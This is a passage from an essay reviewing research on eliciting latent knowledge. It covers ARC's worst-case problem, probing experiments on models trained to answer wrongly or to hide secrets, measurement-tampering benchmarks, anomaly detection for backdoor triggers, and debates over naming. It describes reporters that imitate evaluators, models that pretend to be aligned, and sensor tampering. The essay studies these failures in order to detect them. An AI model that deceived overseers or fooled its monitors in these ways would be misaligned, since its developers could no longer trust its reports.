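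Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum performance. When they trained a model on the hidden labels, it easily learned to recognise a missing diamond, so the difficulty was getting the model to use this ability when the training examples didn't force it to. These results are mildly encouraging for average-case ELK and show that ARC's problem can arise in practice. In this setting, whether the reporter is good or bad affects measured performance.

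However, a high score would not prove that a method had found a direct translator. Suppose the protector adds a decoy rock but the diamond never leaves the vault. A diamond detector should report that everything is fine, while a tampering detector should raise an alarm. Roger and colleagues left such cases out of the scoring because either kind of detector can remove the incentive to tamper. That choice is sensible for safety, but the score can't show which kind of detector a method has found.

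The sensors are also much easier to fool than a person. The researchers wrote the tampering techniques by hand, so people can read the code and work out what happened. A reporter that imitated a careful programmer would do well on this test. Another dataset consists of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. The language model GPT-4 labels both what the auditor would find and whether the AI really succeeds, and these labels are treated as the truth. A reporter that predicted GPT-4's labels perfectly would get a perfect score.

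The benchmark also leaves the objection about optimisation unanswered. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples instead of training an AI to tamper, so nothing in the experiment searches for a plan that would fool the detector.

Mallen and Belrose also point out that they trained the correct answers into their models, while Roger and colleagues did not. A detection method might fail on Roger and colleagues' models because the models don't know the truth, and it might succeed on Mallen and Belrose's because training made the knowledge unusually easy to find. A method that did well on both would therefore be more convincing.

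### Experiments with an answer key

All these experiments need an answer key for scoring, and the method must not have access to it. Mallen and Belrose follow an approach called sandwiching, in which researchers judge a method against experts who know more than the model, but let the method use help only from people who know less than the model. The 2025 experiments on models that hide a planted secret are similar, because the experimenters know the secret and the method has no access to it.

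This is a good way to imitate ARC's problem, but the ignorant human in such an experiment is partly made up. The experimenters grade the reporter's answers against their own beliefs, so they can distinguish a reporter that tells the truth from one that repeats what a poorly informed person believes, but not from one that repeats what they believe themselves.

Robert Huben also objected, in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, that Burns and colleagues scored their method by its accuracy, which measures latent knowledge only if the model knows every right answer. A reporter that perfectly conveyed what the model knew would still score poorly if the model didn't know many of the answers. Mallen and Belrose partly dealt with this by measuring how much a probe trained on the correct labels could recover, which gives a more realistic target than 100%.

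Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and correct answers coincide, in suitable environments, once an agent is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. The objection disappears under those conditions. Otherwise, an honest answer can be wrong, as when a football referee repeats a linesman's mistake, or ignores excellent linesmen because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. Experimenters should therefore be most willing to treat accuracy as a measure of honesty on questions the model clearly has the ability and information to answer.

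### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorems leave a good deal for experiments to settle. Friedl and colleagues require a solution to ELK to produce an honest agent that is also "robustly capable", meaning that it makes the best possible decision in every situation it might face. In their setup, the developers can reward answers based only on what they can observe.

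Their first theorem about evaluators assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and it follows from the reward. The agent gets 1 for matching the evaluator's answer and 0 otherwise, so whenever it expects the evaluator to be wrong, its best policy is to give the same wrong answer.

This depends on the mistakes being predictable. Suppose a software engineer checks programs and always misses a certain type of bug. An agent earns more reward by calling programs with that bug correct. If the engineer instead makes random mistakes in 5% of cases, the agent can't predict them, so it does best by giving its honest opinion. The theorem therefore gives experimenters a reason to prefer a small set of careful labels to a large set with a systematic error.

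In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. Labeling the same questions more carefully would not help, because the labels are already correct.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately if a strategy is indifferent, so the important question is whether real strategies are indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if it may produce either one "for all the developers know", so indifference depends partly on what developers know. Gradient descent is probably more likely to produce some solutions than others. If experiments reliably showed that it tends to produce honest reporters in certain conditions, developers would have a reason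 to reject the theorem's premise in those conditions. Christiano's hypothesis is a claim about this tendency.

The second theorem also does not establish how often the bad agent appears. It would apply both to a strategy that produced an honest agent in 999 of 1,000 training runs and to one that never did, and both would fail the worst-case standard. A developer would care a great deal about the difference, and only experiments can measure it. Harris and colleagues' repeated training runs are a small example of the evidence needed.

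Neither the theorems nor the experiments with Bob's sums and the Python vault deal with ontology mismatch. Even if experimenters learned exactly how often training produces an honest agent under these conditions, they would not know what happens when the AI's concepts stop matching human ones. Christiano was also least sure that truth would remain simple in that case.

Although Friedl and colleagues had just proved a theorem about the strict problem, they still see value in experiments. They hope to see more benchmarks like that of Roger and colleagues, models with hidden knowledge for testing elicitation methods, and studies of whether honest behaviour carries over from easy questions to hard ones. These proposals make up most of the average-case research programme.

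### How much a test should change the odds

A simple calculation shows how much experimental results can inform the choice between reporters. Suppose an AI checks whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer supplies the training labels. The reporter might report whether the program is correct, what the engineer would say, or what a team of security experts would say. Suppose a developer starts with odds of 3 : 2 : 1 on these three possibilities. The numbers are only illustrative, though the 3 : 2 between the first two matches Burns's guess that Christiano was at about 60%.

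The developer multiplies each reporter's number by the probability that the reporter would produce the observed result. All three reporters fit the training labels perfectly. For a test, the security experts take a program and hide a bug that would probably fool the engineer. The AI itself recognises 80% of such bugs, and the engineer would notice 10%.

| Observation | Reports the truth | Imitates the engineer | Imitates the experts | New odds |
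|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits 10,000 training labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 : 2 : 1 |
| Then flags the hidden bug | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 12 : 1 : 4 |
| Or misses the hidden bug | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 : 9 : 1 |

The 10,000 labels do not change the chance that the reporter is truthful, and another million would not either. Testing it on a single hidden bug would raise that chance from 50% to about 71% if the reporter flags the bug, or lower it to about 23% if the reporter misses it.

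But the odds that the reporter tells the truth rather than imitating the experts stay at 3 to 1 whatever happens. If it catches every bug that the experts ever hide, the chance that it tells the truth approaches but can't exceed 75%, a limit set by the experts' own knowledge. ARC's breaker relied on the same limit in 2021 by imagining a simulator of a better-informed human.

The experiments on real models fit this pattern. Mallen and Belrose's results are strong evidence that a probe isn't just predicting the model's output, and Roger and colleagues' test can provide evidence that a reporter isn't just predicting the sensor readings. Neither provides evidence about whether a reporter is predicting what the researchers would say. That may be good enough for a developer whose AI knows less than the best available experts, but it is a serious gap when the AI knows more than anyone who could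 write the test.

Researchers could help close this gap by using questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, an AI could predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, and researchers could compare its internal estimate with what experts expected. If a reporter kept giving answers that surprised the experts and later proved right, that would be evidence that it wasn't imitating them. This works only for questions whose answers eventually become known, and a vault's owner may never find out that the contents were replaced with a perfect fake.

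Burns suggested looking for confident answers to questions that are too hard for people, which doesn't require the developer to know the correct answers. He replied to the objection that people are often confident and wrong by saying that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. This weakens the objection, because the developer could use those questions to identify the honest reporter before asking it about the diamond. The developer would still have to assume that the reporter will stay honest when the questions change.

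Confidence can mislead for other reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a similar attempt to recognise honest reporters without knowing the answers, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can pass by using that state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible, picks one at random and describes it as fact. On a question that people consider 50/50, this reporter would answer with full confidence and be wrong half the time.

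A commenter on Burns's post proposed a method that doesn't require identifying the honest reporter. The developer would search for any simple, consistent way of classifying plans that separates a new plan from plans that are obviously good. If the search found one, the developer would treat the new plan as dangerous. This should catch every plan the model knows to be bad, provided the model's own belief is among the classifications the search can find. It would also reject good plans that a person would wrongly fear, which the commenter thought acceptable in many applications. Whether the search can find the model's belief again depends on how simply the model represents the truth.

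## Whether the looser usage drew effort away from the strict problem

Experiments on existing models can inform the worst-case problem, but the people who run them might otherwise have worked on that problem directly. Few researchers work on alignment theory, and someone who spends a year improving probes has one less year to work on training strategies and counterexamples. If the shared name persuaded such people that probing was ELK, fewer of them could have ended up working on the strict problem, even though no one decided to abandon it.

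The argument that the looser usage drew effort away from the strict problem is mostly a reconstruction. Paul Christiano comes closest to stating part of it. When he came back to run ARC, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that the safety community was undervaluing the kind of work ARC does. He did not blame the looser meaning of ELK, so that part of the argument is an inference.

### What ARC did after 2021

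ARC posed the problem and employed the people most committed to it, so its own choices are the best evidence on whether the looser usage drew effort away from it. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that another year of work would bring them much closer to a solution, or at least show them why the problem was so difficult. Their favourite approach was to ask *why* a model's predictions fit together so well. When a model predicts that several cameras will all show a diamond, the usual reason is that there is a diamond. If ARC could state that reason precisely, it could check whether the same reason applied to a new plan.

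To do this, ARC needed a definition of "explanation" that is looser than mathematical proof, because nobody expects to prove much about a large network. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which ARC published in November 2022, addresses a problem that ARC described as "currently central to our approach" to ELK. The presumption treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Near one million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one in 14 × 14, or roughly 200, values of *n*. That estimate can then be improved by noting that *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even. Mathematicians routinely reason this way but have no formal rules for it, and ARC wanted rules that a computer could apply to a neural network.

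Later that month, Christiano explained how such arguments could help with ELK in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection means finding the normal explanation for a model's behaviour on trusted examples, then flagging any new case this explanation doesn't cover. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the training data because nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), the vault stops a thief (9.99%), or somebody fools the camera (0.01%). The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident the bad ones account for less than 0.1% of cases.

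The detector considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the training data. The first two reasons together cover 99.99%, so they qualify. A plan that fools the camera relies on neither, so the detector flags it. A plan that stops a thief passes, because any set without the second reason covers too little of the data. But if thefts had been rare in training, and the vault had stopped a thief in only 0.05% of cases, the first reason would meet the threshold by itself. The detector would then flag a good defence as suspicious.

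Christiano considered this a severe problem. He hoped to solve it by adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the event that explains both readings. If the vault stops a thief, both sensors look normal because the diamond is safe. If a thief instead tampers with both sensors, no such event comes between the thief's actions and the readings. He had mostly put this idea aside until ARC knew what its explanations would look like.

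ARC was still trying to solve the problem in the worst case, but Christiano wrote in late November 2022 that it had shifted almost entirely to this one approach "over the last year". Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known average-case method, appeared less than two weeks later, so it can't have caused the shift.

Christiano even encouraged experimenters to work on anomaly detection rather than attack ELK directly, because he thought existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK" but do pose hard anomaly detection problems. He suggested, for example, giving a model a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, then testing whether a detector can recognise inputs containing the trigger. On this view, experiments labelled "ELK" were a poor use of an experimenter's time, but experimenters and theorists weren't competing for the same problem.

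EleutherAI, which had used the ELK name for its research on probes, took up a version of this suggestion. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* (EleutherAI, 2024) reported good performance on many tasks, but the mechanistic methods did not consistently beat simpler ones that looked only at activations. Here a group from the average-case side spent time on an idea from ARC's theory, which is a small example of effort moving in the opposite direction from what the displacement argument predicts.

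### Doubts and a narrower goal

Mark Xu, who wrote the 2021 report with two others, was still working on anomaly detection at ARC when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast. In October 2024 ARC still treated ELK as one of the two central problems it was trying to solve. David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, gave the first detailed public account of what was going wrong.

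In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) doubted that ARC could say which facts about a model need explaining. A language model that reads "Barack" will predict "Obama", but nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became famous, so an explanation has to accept this as a brute fact about the training data. But if it may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it will fail to detect a model that is only pretending to be nice. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts an explanation may accept. He also worried that an automated search for explanations would waste effort. If a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, a search that rewards deeper explanations might try to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, even though the model never connected the two facts.

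An ARC researcher replying to Matolcsi agreed that some of these problems were serious, including false alarms in anomaly detection. In 2026 Christiano replied that ARC had since changed its plan and now aimed to explain everything that follows from computation alone, treating only facts about the outside world as given. He thought this made the programme bolder and easier to prove wrong. Matolcsi's criticisms concern the mathematics of explanation, and he did not suggest that ARC was losing out to people who train probes.

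By the time Christiano replied, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had also chosen a more specific goal. According to its *Competing with sampling* (2025), most of that year's progress came from trying to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling can. The difference shows up in estimating what share of the numbers below about a billion have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 sampled numbers do, ordinary sampling suggests 52% for the whole range. ARC's kind of estimator would start from a presumption of 50% and adjust only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so its answer would stay almost exactly 50%. ARC wants an estimator that doesn't assume unseen cases resemble seen ones, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input its developers try.

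Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that anomaly detection was now an optional part of the resulting programme and "mostly on the back burner". He said that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic.

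ARC stopped using the name "ELK" for the work in Winer's post, where the term doesn't appear, but it didn't entirely give up the problem. Two footnotes mention the hacked camera, and Winer notes there that anomaly detection could help distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone tampered with the cameras. Another footnote keeps much of the original aim. Winer hopes to record each fact as the model learns it during training, so that ARC's estimate of the chance of catastrophe accounts for scientific facts that the model knows and people don't. He thinks extracting all those facts from a finished model would be infeasible.

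Winer also uses the phrase "average case", but he means an average over networks with random weights, not average-case ELK. Trained networks are far from random, so Winer hopes to describe their structure well enough that what remains looks random. He calls this an attempt to turn worst-case instances into average-case ones, so his use of the phrase doesn't mean that ARC had adopted the experimenters' approach.

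In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a technical reason for the delay. He still thinks explanations could help train an AI on the causes of what people observe, not just on the observations. This is the part of the plan closest to ELK, but ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. That order is sensible, since a detector that compares explanations can't work without explanations to compare.

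### Counting the tagged posts

ARC is only one organisation, and the looser usage might have had more effect on outsiders. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, keeps a list of posts tagged "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". It contains 109 posts up to the first half of 2026. A rough sort, mainly by title, gives these numbers:

| Period | Theory, proposals and general discussion | Work on existing models, and discussion of it | Total |
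|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2021 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| January–June 2022 | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| July–December 2022 | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| January–June 2023 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| July–December 2023 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| January–June 2024 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| July–December 2024 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| July–December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The theoretical posts cluster around ARC's prize contest. Twenty-four of the tagged posts date from January to March 2022, when people were entering the contest and ARC was judging it, and only nine from the next three months. CCS did not appear until December, and of the 52 posts before it, just one seems to be about an experiment. So outsiders' interest in the strict problem had already dropped sharply when the forum had almost no average-case work to compete with it.

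The next drop fits the displacement argument better. Theoretical posts fell from 19 in the second half of 2022 to five in the first half of 2023, just after CCS appeared. Four of the 19 were Christiano's posts about explanations and anomaly detection, and at least three were introductions or summaries, which the forum needed only a few of. Excluding those seven leaves 12, more than twice as many as in the following six months.

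At least one person on the list changed direction. Fabien Roger published an introduction to ELK in September 2022 and his experiments on CCS the following March. But it's hard to call this a loss to the strict problem, because he later helped build the measurement-tampering benchmark, which tests something much closer to ARC's original scenario than CCS does. We also can't tell from the list what the others would have done if CCS had never appeared.

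These counts are a poor guide to anything but timing. ARC received 197 proposals in early 2022, but only 24 tagged posts date from those three months, so the list misses most of the work on the strict problem even in its busiest period. It also misses average-case work, including Mallen and Belrose's paper on models trained to make errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Posts also differ in how much effort they represent. ARC spent much of 2022 on how to formalise explanations, and the resulting paper counts the same as a newcomer's short question.

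The count also misses theoretical work that ARC did after changing its vocabulary. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a similar list of posts about the organisation, includes its 2023 prizes for matrix completion problems, its 2024 work on estimating rare events and its 2025 report on competing with sampling. None of these has the ELK tag. Some of the apparent decline in strict work is therefore due to theorists using other names for parts of the same programme.

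### Other reasons for the decline

The difficulty of the strict problem is enough to explain much of why researchers worked on other things. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance nobody could find the explanations his plan required. Matolcsi reported that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which he thought was too high. In 2026 Christiano put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. An outsider who had watched ARC find counterexamples to one proposal after another could reasonably decide to work on something else, whether or not probes were available.

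Even if researchers left the strict problem because it was hard, the looser usage may have made leaving easier. A researcher who is stuck is more likely to switch to a related problem if it offers quick results, and more likely still if it has the same name.

Once the contest ended, researchers also lost the chance to win a prize or have ARC judge their entries. ARC later offered rewards for other problems, such as matrix completion, but these were part of its new mathematical programme and did not give former entrants a place to submit a new reporter.

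ARC also made its newer work hard to join. Matolcsi wrote that ARC had never written down many of the key questions it was studying, so the public, including potential job applicants, knew little about its plans. He had volunteered to fix this soon after he arrived, but kept putting it off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He took part of the blame for how little ARC had published about it. If a full-time researcher at ARC could not explain the programme after a year, an outsider had little chance of contributing to it. Meanwhile, anyone could download the code for CCS. This gave average-case work an advantage that ARC could have reduced by writing more.

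The newer goal may be easier to share with other researchers. Winer wrote that ARC can give academics in different fields the kinds of network they know best. This work offers a concrete task with a clear measure of success, which is also what attracted experimenters to CCS, and ARC has kept its worst-case ambition. This suggests that the strict problem lost people partly because it lacked such tasks, and that loosening the definition wasn't the only way to create them.

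Other jobs competed for the same researchers. In September 2022 ARC was hiring for a separate project that tested whether AI systems had dangerous capabilities, and its staff went on to test GPT-4 and Claude. Matolcsi stresses that this work had nothing to do with ARC's theory and that the two groups shared an organisation only for convenience. Christiano left for a time to become head of AI safety at the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, where, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his role was to design and conduct tests of frontier models. Although he did not leave to train probes, his absence probably set back work on the strict problem more than the loss of any number of contest entrants.

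There is much less evidence about whether the looser usage diverted funding. A funder might have supported average-case projects believing they would help solve ARC's problem, but no funder is on record as having done so, or as having turned down theoretical work for that reason. ARC was still advertising for theoretical researchers in June 2023, six months after CCS appeared.

In an undated account of its plans, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also said it expected to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew large enough to branch out. It did not list the success of other people's experiments as a reason to change course. What happened later looks more like growing pessimism, as ARC narrowed its goal when parts of the plan turned out to be harder than it had hoped.

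Christiano's complaint that the community undervalues ARC's work covers far more than ELK. He sorts most current alignment research into attempts to shape how models generalise from training, to prevent malicious behaviour, and to detect misalignment. Average-case ELK is a small part of that research, so the imbalance he describes would remain even if every researcher who works on probes had chosen theory instead. He also does not want most people to switch, since he thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into building scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods.

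He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's approach as the best single backup if they do. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. That would be a large effect for one small organisation. If he is roughly right, drawing even a few capable theorists away from such work would be a real loss, but blaming the looser meaning of ELK would require evidence that it drew them away.

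There is little evidence that the looser usage drew effort away from the strict problem. Average-case work probably had little influence on ARC, which changed direction before CCS appeared and gave technical reasons for each later change. Average-case work may have attracted some newcomers in 2023 who would otherwise have written proposals for the strict problem. That could explain the drop in theoretical posts that year, but so could the difficulty of the problem and ARC's silence about its plans. Interviews with people who entered the 2022 contest would be better evidence than any count of posts, especially if they could say what they worked on next and why.

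The looser usage also did not stop people from finding the strict problem again. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues based their impossibility theorem on ARC's original definition. By then, four years after the contest, ARC itself had largely stopped using the name.

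## Whether qualified or new names remove the confusion

While ARC was dropping the name "ELK", other researchers were trying to qualify or replace it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguished "worst-case ELK" from "average-case ELK" in their post on contrast-consistent search (CCS). Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used a new term for a related task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The table compares six of these labels.

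| Label | Who used it | What a reader learns | What a reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Empirical ELK" | A reviewer of the CCS paper | Researchers ran experiments | What counts as success |
| "Average-case ELK" | Farquhar and colleagues, and the same reviewer | A method may sometimes fail | Which models and questions the average covers |
| "ELK-style problem" | Farquhar and colleagues | The problem resembles ARC's | How it differs |
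| "Measurement tampering detection" | Roger and colleagues | Which failure the method should catch | Whether it can answer any other question |
| "Unsupervised elicitation" | Wen and colleagues | The method trains without labels | What it draws out, and who can check it |
| "Secret elicitation" | Cywiński and colleagues (October 2025) | The model does not state what it knows | Whether anyone else knows it |

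Adding "worst-case" or "average-case" to "ELK" can make clear which advice applies, when "ELK" alone would not. Farquhar and colleagues had liked CCS for avoiding human labels, because people easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows and what it actually knows. They later added a note saying that avoiding labels matters most in the worst case, and that in many average-case situations using labels is probably feasible and a good place to start.

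Their phrase "ELK-style problem" is vaguer, but they explained it, and the explanation is much more useful than the label. The researcher writes down a property that the model's knowledge should have, makes it mathematically precise, and searches the model for features that have it.

### "Empirical" and "average-case"

The reviewer described the CCS paper as a variant of "empirical, average-case ELK". Both words fit the paper, but neither implies the other, because "empirical" describes how researchers study a problem and "average-case" describes how much failure they will accept.

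Experimenters can look for failures instead of measuring typical performance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. In those tests, truth was often the most prominent feature, the training data contained equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question had an answer the model could give. The researchers built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

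In one challenge, a method had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair, after the researchers had added a distraction, such as a character's approval, to one of the two at random. In another, it had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. A third mixed maths problems with political value judgments, to test whether a method would be less confident when there was no right answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three.

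Canavan and colleagues did something close to the job of ARC's breaker, but with real models. They departed from ARC's standard by choosing problems they expected developers to face in practice, so a contrived but possible network would not have counted against a method.

Theorists can also study averages, as ARC does in its work on networks with random weights, and a single piece of theory can involve both averages and worst cases. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of methods that improve a model by making its answers fit together, ranks possible starting models by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the cases that might arise. It then concludes that a pretrained model offers the tightest "worst-case guarantee" among the available starting points.

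Even "worst-case" and "average-case" are incomplete until a researcher says what varies. Wen and colleagues tested their algorithm under "worst-case initialization", with all its starting labels wrong, and its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately. This test covered the worst case over starting labels for one model and one dataset, not over the ways a model might reason internally.

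Averages can change just as much with the choice of cases. Mallen, Belrose and colleagues tested probes on models that answer wrongly when a prompt names "Bob". On the Mistral 7B model, CCS recovered 67% of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour when every question used the same prompt template, but none of it with a mixture of ten or more templates. The best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. "Average-case" describes both sets of results, though they support very different opinions of CCS.

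Farquhar and colleagues proposed a standard for methods that don't aim at the worst case. Researchers should at least show that the features they find don't also track something other than knowledge, and that they reflect what the model itself knows rather than what a character it is simulating knows. This gives experimenters a definite goal, which the term "average-case" does not.

### What "unsupervised" leaves out

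Wen and colleagues' algorithm starts with a handful of randomly labelled examples, then adds and revises labels to raise the score

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

Here *D* is the set of labelled examples. *P*(*D*) is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, *I*(*D*) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For example, *D* scores well if the model labels both "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" as true, because each label makes the other easier to predict.

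"Unsupervised" is accurate for this search because it uses no human labels, though people still describe the task and supply the rules about which labels contradict each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats the optimisation as unsupervised and the whole training pipeline as semi-supervised. Canavan and colleagues also needed correct answers for some of their "unsupervised" probes to decide whether a high score meant true or false.

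The label also doesn't indicate what the algorithm can draw out. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. Their algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The algorithm can draw out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. In ARC's story, the important fact is whether someone has tampered with a camera, and nobody knows whether that fact would be prominent.

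### From "latent" to "secret"

"Latent" was ambiguous before anyone replaced it. Friedl and colleagues point out that ARC's report never specifies who the knowledge is hidden from. They take it to be the person asking the questions. One of their examples is Neptune. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Until that sighting, the planet was latent for all of them, even though nobody was keeping it secret.

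In May 2025, Cywiński and colleagues put "eliciting latent knowledge" in the title of their paper on models that give hints about a word they never say. The abstract already called the wider problem "eliciting secret knowledge". Their October paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, defines secret elicitation as discovering "knowledge that an AI possesses but does not explicitly verbalize". Both papers include the hint-giving game, so part of the task stayed the same while its name changed.

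The October paper adds two more kinds of model. One follows encoded instructions that it does not reveal, and the other behaves as if it knows the user's gender. When asked how much iron the user needs, a model trained to treat the user as a woman recommends 18 mg a day, while one trained to treat the user as a man recommends 8 mg. Both deny knowing the user's gender. A second language model that saw only these denials guessed the gender correctly about 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead had the trained model write the *user's* next message, the second model guessed correctly about 98% of the time. The same method worked only about 7% of the time in the word game.

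The October paper cites neither ARC's 2021 report nor the team's own paper from May. Cywiński and colleagues don't explain why they changed the term. Samuel Marks, one of the paper's two main advisers, had won a prize in ARC's contest, so unfamiliarity with ARC's problem can't explain why its report isn't cited.

"Secret" suits these models better than "latent" because the researchers trained them to withhold something. It also makes a reader less likely to think that the answers were beyond human knowledge. But the word would be misleading for ARC's problem, because a human simulator need not have learned to keep anything secret.

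### What new names cost

Researchers who choose a new name can lose the connection to related work. Wen and colleagues do not cite ARC's report, although one of their experiments is relevant to it and one of them, Collin Burns, had compared his earlier method to ELK. In that experiment, they gave their algorithm pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time and the algorithm 80%, about as often as a model trained on the correct labels.

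A reporter that imitated those annotators would have scored about 60%, so the result is evidence that the algorithm drew out something the annotators couldn't have supplied, which is what ARC wanted from a reporter. The researchers could still check the algorithm's answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Someone who followed ELK research by name could easily miss this experiment.

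More names also mean more definitions to learn, and people don't always keep the new categories apart. Chereddy presents ELK and secret elicitation as two neighbouring fields, and credits the definition of ELK to the CCS paper. The hidden-word experiments now had their own term, but ELK hadn't regained the meaning ARC gave it. Friedl and colleagues describe the measurement-tampering datasets as benchmarks for ELK, even though the datasets' creators had chosen a narrower name.

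A narrow name can also be stretched to cover a test that readers would not guess from the name alone. Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as an AI manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. In one of their four datasets, each example has a passage of text and a list of conditions, such as "joy" or "technical tone", and every condition that the text meets triggers changes to the text. The method has to work out whether the text met the last condition, when other conditions may have caused similar changes. There is no AI plan and no sensor. The researchers call this setup "very artificial and convoluted", but think it shares some structure with real tampering.

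New names may also reduce the attention ARC's problem gets, since readers of a paper that uses a different term are less likely to come across the 2021 report. Nobody has measured this effect. Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about overloaded terms, however, is a reason to give different tasks different names.

Roger and colleagues found a good compromise. They named the task after the failure they wanted to detect and stated that their diamond dataset came from the scenario in ARC's report. This takes one sentence and a citation, and it lets readers compare the two problems. Keeping the old name and describing ARC's idea correctly isn't enough. Harris and colleagues did both but didn't explain that their experiments left out ARC's hard case.

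### A claim rewritten

An abstract has room for details that no label can hold. The abstract by Mallen, Belrose and colleagues describes their models and probes clearly, then concludes: "Our results show promise for eliciting reliable knowledge from capable but untrusted models". A version that named the limits of the test might read:

> We fine-tuned language models to give wrong answers whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". We knew all the correct answers and scored the probes against them. The best probe, which was trained only on easy questions in prompts without "Bob", recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour on harder questions with "Bob". We did not test questions that people cannot answer, models whose concepts differ from human ones, or models trained to fool a probe. The results do not show that a probe would work on every model.

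The original abstract already covers the first and third sentences. The other three add about 50 words. They state who knows the answers and which of ARC's conditions the experiment omits, so a theorist could see how the result bears on the strict problem without reading the whole paper. They don't weaken the finding that probes can recover correct answers from a model that gives wrong ones.

The rewritten version is less exciting, and a researcher competing for space at a conference has little reason to volunteer a list of untested conditions. Reviewers could ask for one, as they already ask for limitations sections. Putting the list in the abstract matters because many people don't read past it.

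The same details would have revealed more in the abstract of *MechELK*, because Park and colleagues would have had to write there that the user supplies the answer in advance.
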